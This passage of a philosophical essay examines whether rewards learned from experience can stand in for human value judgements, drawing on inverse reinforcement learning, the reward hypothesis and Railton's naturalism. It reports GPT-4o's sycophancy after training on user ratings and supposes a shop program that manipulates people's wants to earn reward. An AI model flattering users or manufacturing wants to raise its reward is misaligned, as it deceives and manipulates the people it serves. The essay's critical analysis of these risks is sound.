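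Before the release, the model did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It completed the release on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began to restore the old version the next day.

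OpenAI changed several things at once, so this wasn't a clean test of user ratings as a reward, and the company is cautious about how much each change contributed. Silver and Sutton could also object that a click a few seconds after reading an answer isn't the sort of consequence they had in mind. Similarly, OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, that it focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

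Waiting longer would probably catch some harmful flattery, such as encouragement to quit a job that the user later misses. But a user who hears every day that their poems are brilliant may stay satisfied for years. OpenAI needed a standard that didn't come from the ratings to call this a failure, and it had one in its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Experience did help the company notice the problem quickly, partly through feedback after the release. But the users who tried the model beforehand had liked it, so people at OpenAI had to decide which reactions to trust.

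### Can a system read values off behaviour?

Since ratings can mislead, a developer might prefer to watch what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. Suppose the user of the fitness assistant regularly goes to the gym at eleven at night and then sleeps for six hours. They may care little about sleep, in which case the assistant should choose plan A, or they may care a lot but be bad at leaving work on time, in which case plan B would be better.

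Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward R, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner p, which stands for how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. Together these produce the person's behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

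The observer knows only π, and many combinations of p and R produce it. For example, suppose a father loses a game of chess to his daughter:

| What he wants (R) | How he chooses his moves (p) |
|---|---|
| To win | Badly |
| To lose | Well |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit that ignores what he wants |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |

The first two rows have opposite goals. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner, −p, that treats every goal as p would treat its reverse. Giving −p the goal −R therefore produces the same behaviour as giving p the goal R: (−p)(−R) = p(R).

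More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If the father beats strong players at his club, we can conclude that he let his daughter win only by assuming that he is about equally rational in both places, and his moves alone can't prove this.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. In any reasonable programming language, adding two minus signs makes the program hardly any longer, so the goal of winning and the goal of losing are about equally simple. The explanations in the last two rows are among the simplest of all. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include all their particular biases.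 For instance, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue from examples that the sensible account is longer, and don't claim to have proved it.

They also describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds that her hand is better, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot and be taking his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. Examining how her brain reached the decision could show which motive she had, but only if we knew what its internal states refer to, which is the symbol grounding problem again.

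Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". It seems better to treat it as a gap that comes before Hume's, because what Alice wants is a fact about her. Even if a program identified her goal correctly, someone would still have to decide whether to help her achieve it.

People guess one another's goals fairly well in everyday life. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as rational. They hope to build a minimal set of such assumptions into AI systems. Assuming that people usually make some progress towards their goals would rule out the most absurd explanations, but it wouldn't settle whether the late-night gym-goer cares little about sleep or has poor self-control. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also concludes that methods based only on behaviour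 have to make strong assumptions. People don't always share these assumptions. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The problem gets worse if the system that observes people also influences them. An online shop's program might show people a manipulative advertisement, record that they bought the product and treat the purchases as evidence that they like it. If the program is rewarded for satisfying apparent wants, it can get more reward by giving people wants that are easy to satisfy.

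### Can one number represent what people want?

Even if we knew exactly what a person wanted, reinforcement learning would require us to express it as a single number. Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004 holds that this is always possible. It states that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of one number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, interpret a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. They prove that a suitable reward exists for each step if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

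| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
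| Temporal indifference | Adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event |

The first four come from economics. Bowling and colleagues added the last one so that the reward for a step can depend on that step alone.

Reasonable people can reject some of these conditions. Someone choosing between justice and mercy may think that neither is better, without thinking that they are equally good. If they were equally good, a little more mercy would make mercy the better choice, but often it doesn't.

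Ordinary rules can also violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to be as fast as possible while using at most 5 units of energy per trip on average. The fast route takes 20 minutes and uses 6 units, and the slow route takes 40 minutes and uses 4, so the company chooses the slow one. Now suppose half of all trips have to follow a third route, which takes 30 minutes and uses 2 units. Combined with this route, the fast one averages 25 minutes and 4 units, and the slow one averages 35 minutes and 3 units. Both combinations are within the limit, so the company now prefers the fast route, a reversal that independence doesn't allow.

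Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with limits of this kind don't always fit their definition of a goal. One could equally conclude that the definition is too narrow, since a limit on average energy use is a normal instruction. They have a stronger answer to the objection that people often behave irrationally, because someone can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, if the hypothesis is true, a reward can express only goals whose values are comparable and share a common scale. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that a single scale also loses the hierarchy among a person's values. Suppose two users both treat an hour of sleep as worth 5 beats, but one enjoys sleeping and the other only hopes it will lower their blood pressure. Learning that it doesn't would give only the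 second user a reason to change the weight, and the number 5 doesn't record this difference.

Even for someone who meets all five conditions, the theorem takes the preferences as given and shows only that a matching reward exists. This holds whether the person wants to cure people or poison them.

### The case for experience as evidence

Facts learned from experience and values supplied by people are harder to keep apart in real life than in the discussion so far, because many value judgements depend on beliefs that can turn out to be false. In the early twentieth century, doctors commonly ordered weeks of bed rest after a heart attack because they thought moving was dangerous. When it emerged that patients who got up sooner did no worse, doctors lost their reason for thinking that patients ought to stay in bed. Even Hume accepted something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia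 of Philosophy, he thought that a passion based on a mistaken belief gives way once the person corrects the belief.

People also find out what matters to them by trying things. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that the best judges of two pleasures are the people who have experienced both. A user who has spent a month on each exercise plan knows something about exhaustion that a table of heart rates couldn't have taught them. Similarly, the knee patients knew something about their pain that the radiologists' grades left out.

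But people can get used to things that harm them. In a 2003 experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues, volunteers spent only four or six hours a night in bed for two weeks. Their performance on attention tests kept getting worse, but after the first few days their reported sleepiness rose only slightly. A fitness assistant that relied on its user's reports of tiredness might conclude that plan A was no longer doing harm.

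Ethical naturalists go further and hold that facts about what is good are part of the natural world, so people can investigate them as they investigate other facts. In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person is roughly what they would want for themselves if they had full and vivid knowledge and made no mistakes in reasoning. In one of his examples, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, although milk would make him feel worse and clear fluids would make him feel better. With full knowledge, he would want himself to drink clear fluids. If he happens to try them and recovers, he may start to want them, and he will have learned something about his own good from experience.

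A naturalist can agree with Hume that nobody can deduce "ought" from "is" and still think that experience can provide evidence about value. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, though nobody could have deduced it from the meaning of "water". Thermometer readings can be good evidence for a theory of heat without logically implying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on some interpretations, Hume's passage on "is" and "ought" leaves room for probable arguments of this kind.

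If Railton is right, there may be a correct weight for the user's sleep: the one they would choose for themselves if they fully understood what both plans would do to their life. Their reported satisfaction would then be a fallible measurement of what is good for them, just as an oximeter reading is a fallible measurement of blood oxygen. This is the best answer to the relocation argument, because it makes choosing a reward more like choosing an instrument, which people can check against other instruments.

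This answer helps people more than it helps a typical reinforcement-learning system. A user can notice that their pulse is slower but their life is worse, and conclude that a slower pulse was the wrong goal. A system trained only to lower the user's heart rate cannot reach that conclusion, because the reward defines success for it. Silver and Sutton's design lets the user's feedback correct the weights but has no way to correct the feedback itself. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a system that treats a person's goal as unknown and learns about it from what the person does. That is closer to Railton's picture, but such a system still needs assumptions about how people's actions relate to their goals, the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

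Naturalism also helps less when people's interests conflict. Railton proposed that morality counts everyone's interests equally, and suggested that societies can learn this from experience too, because groups whose interests they neglect tend to become discontented. Suppose the neighbour loses 20 minutes of sleep a night because of the treadmill. The user and the neighbour may each know exactly what the other stands to lose and still disagree about who should give way. Counting their interests equally would be a reasonable way to decide, but someone who thinks people may do as they like in their own homes could reject it without being wrong about how much sleep the neighbour loses.

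### What happens to each judgement

Measured results can replace human judgements that are really predictions. An expert who rates an exercise plan for its effect on heart rate is guessing what the plan will do, and that guess is unnecessary once the assistant has tried the plan and measured the effect. A rater who marks down a sacrifice in chess is also making a prediction, which can be tested by playing out the game. Measurement can replace much of what raters do, provided that people agree on the goal and can observe the outcome in time.

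Living with a result can help people judge how much it matters to them. Before trying a plan that shortens their sleep by half an hour a night, for example, users can only imagine what that is like. Developers should therefore ask them again after a few months and compare their answers with a measure such as an attention test, in case they have got used to being tired.

Someone still has to decide which results count, whose results count and how to trade them off. With labelled data, thousands of annotators may make these decisions implicitly, one item at a time. With a reward, a few people can make them for everyone before training starts. If a company gives its fitness assistant to a million people and values an hour of sleep at 2 beats, many of them could lose half an hour of sleep a night because of one engineer's choice. But if the company shows this number in the settings, a user can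 change it before losing any sleep.
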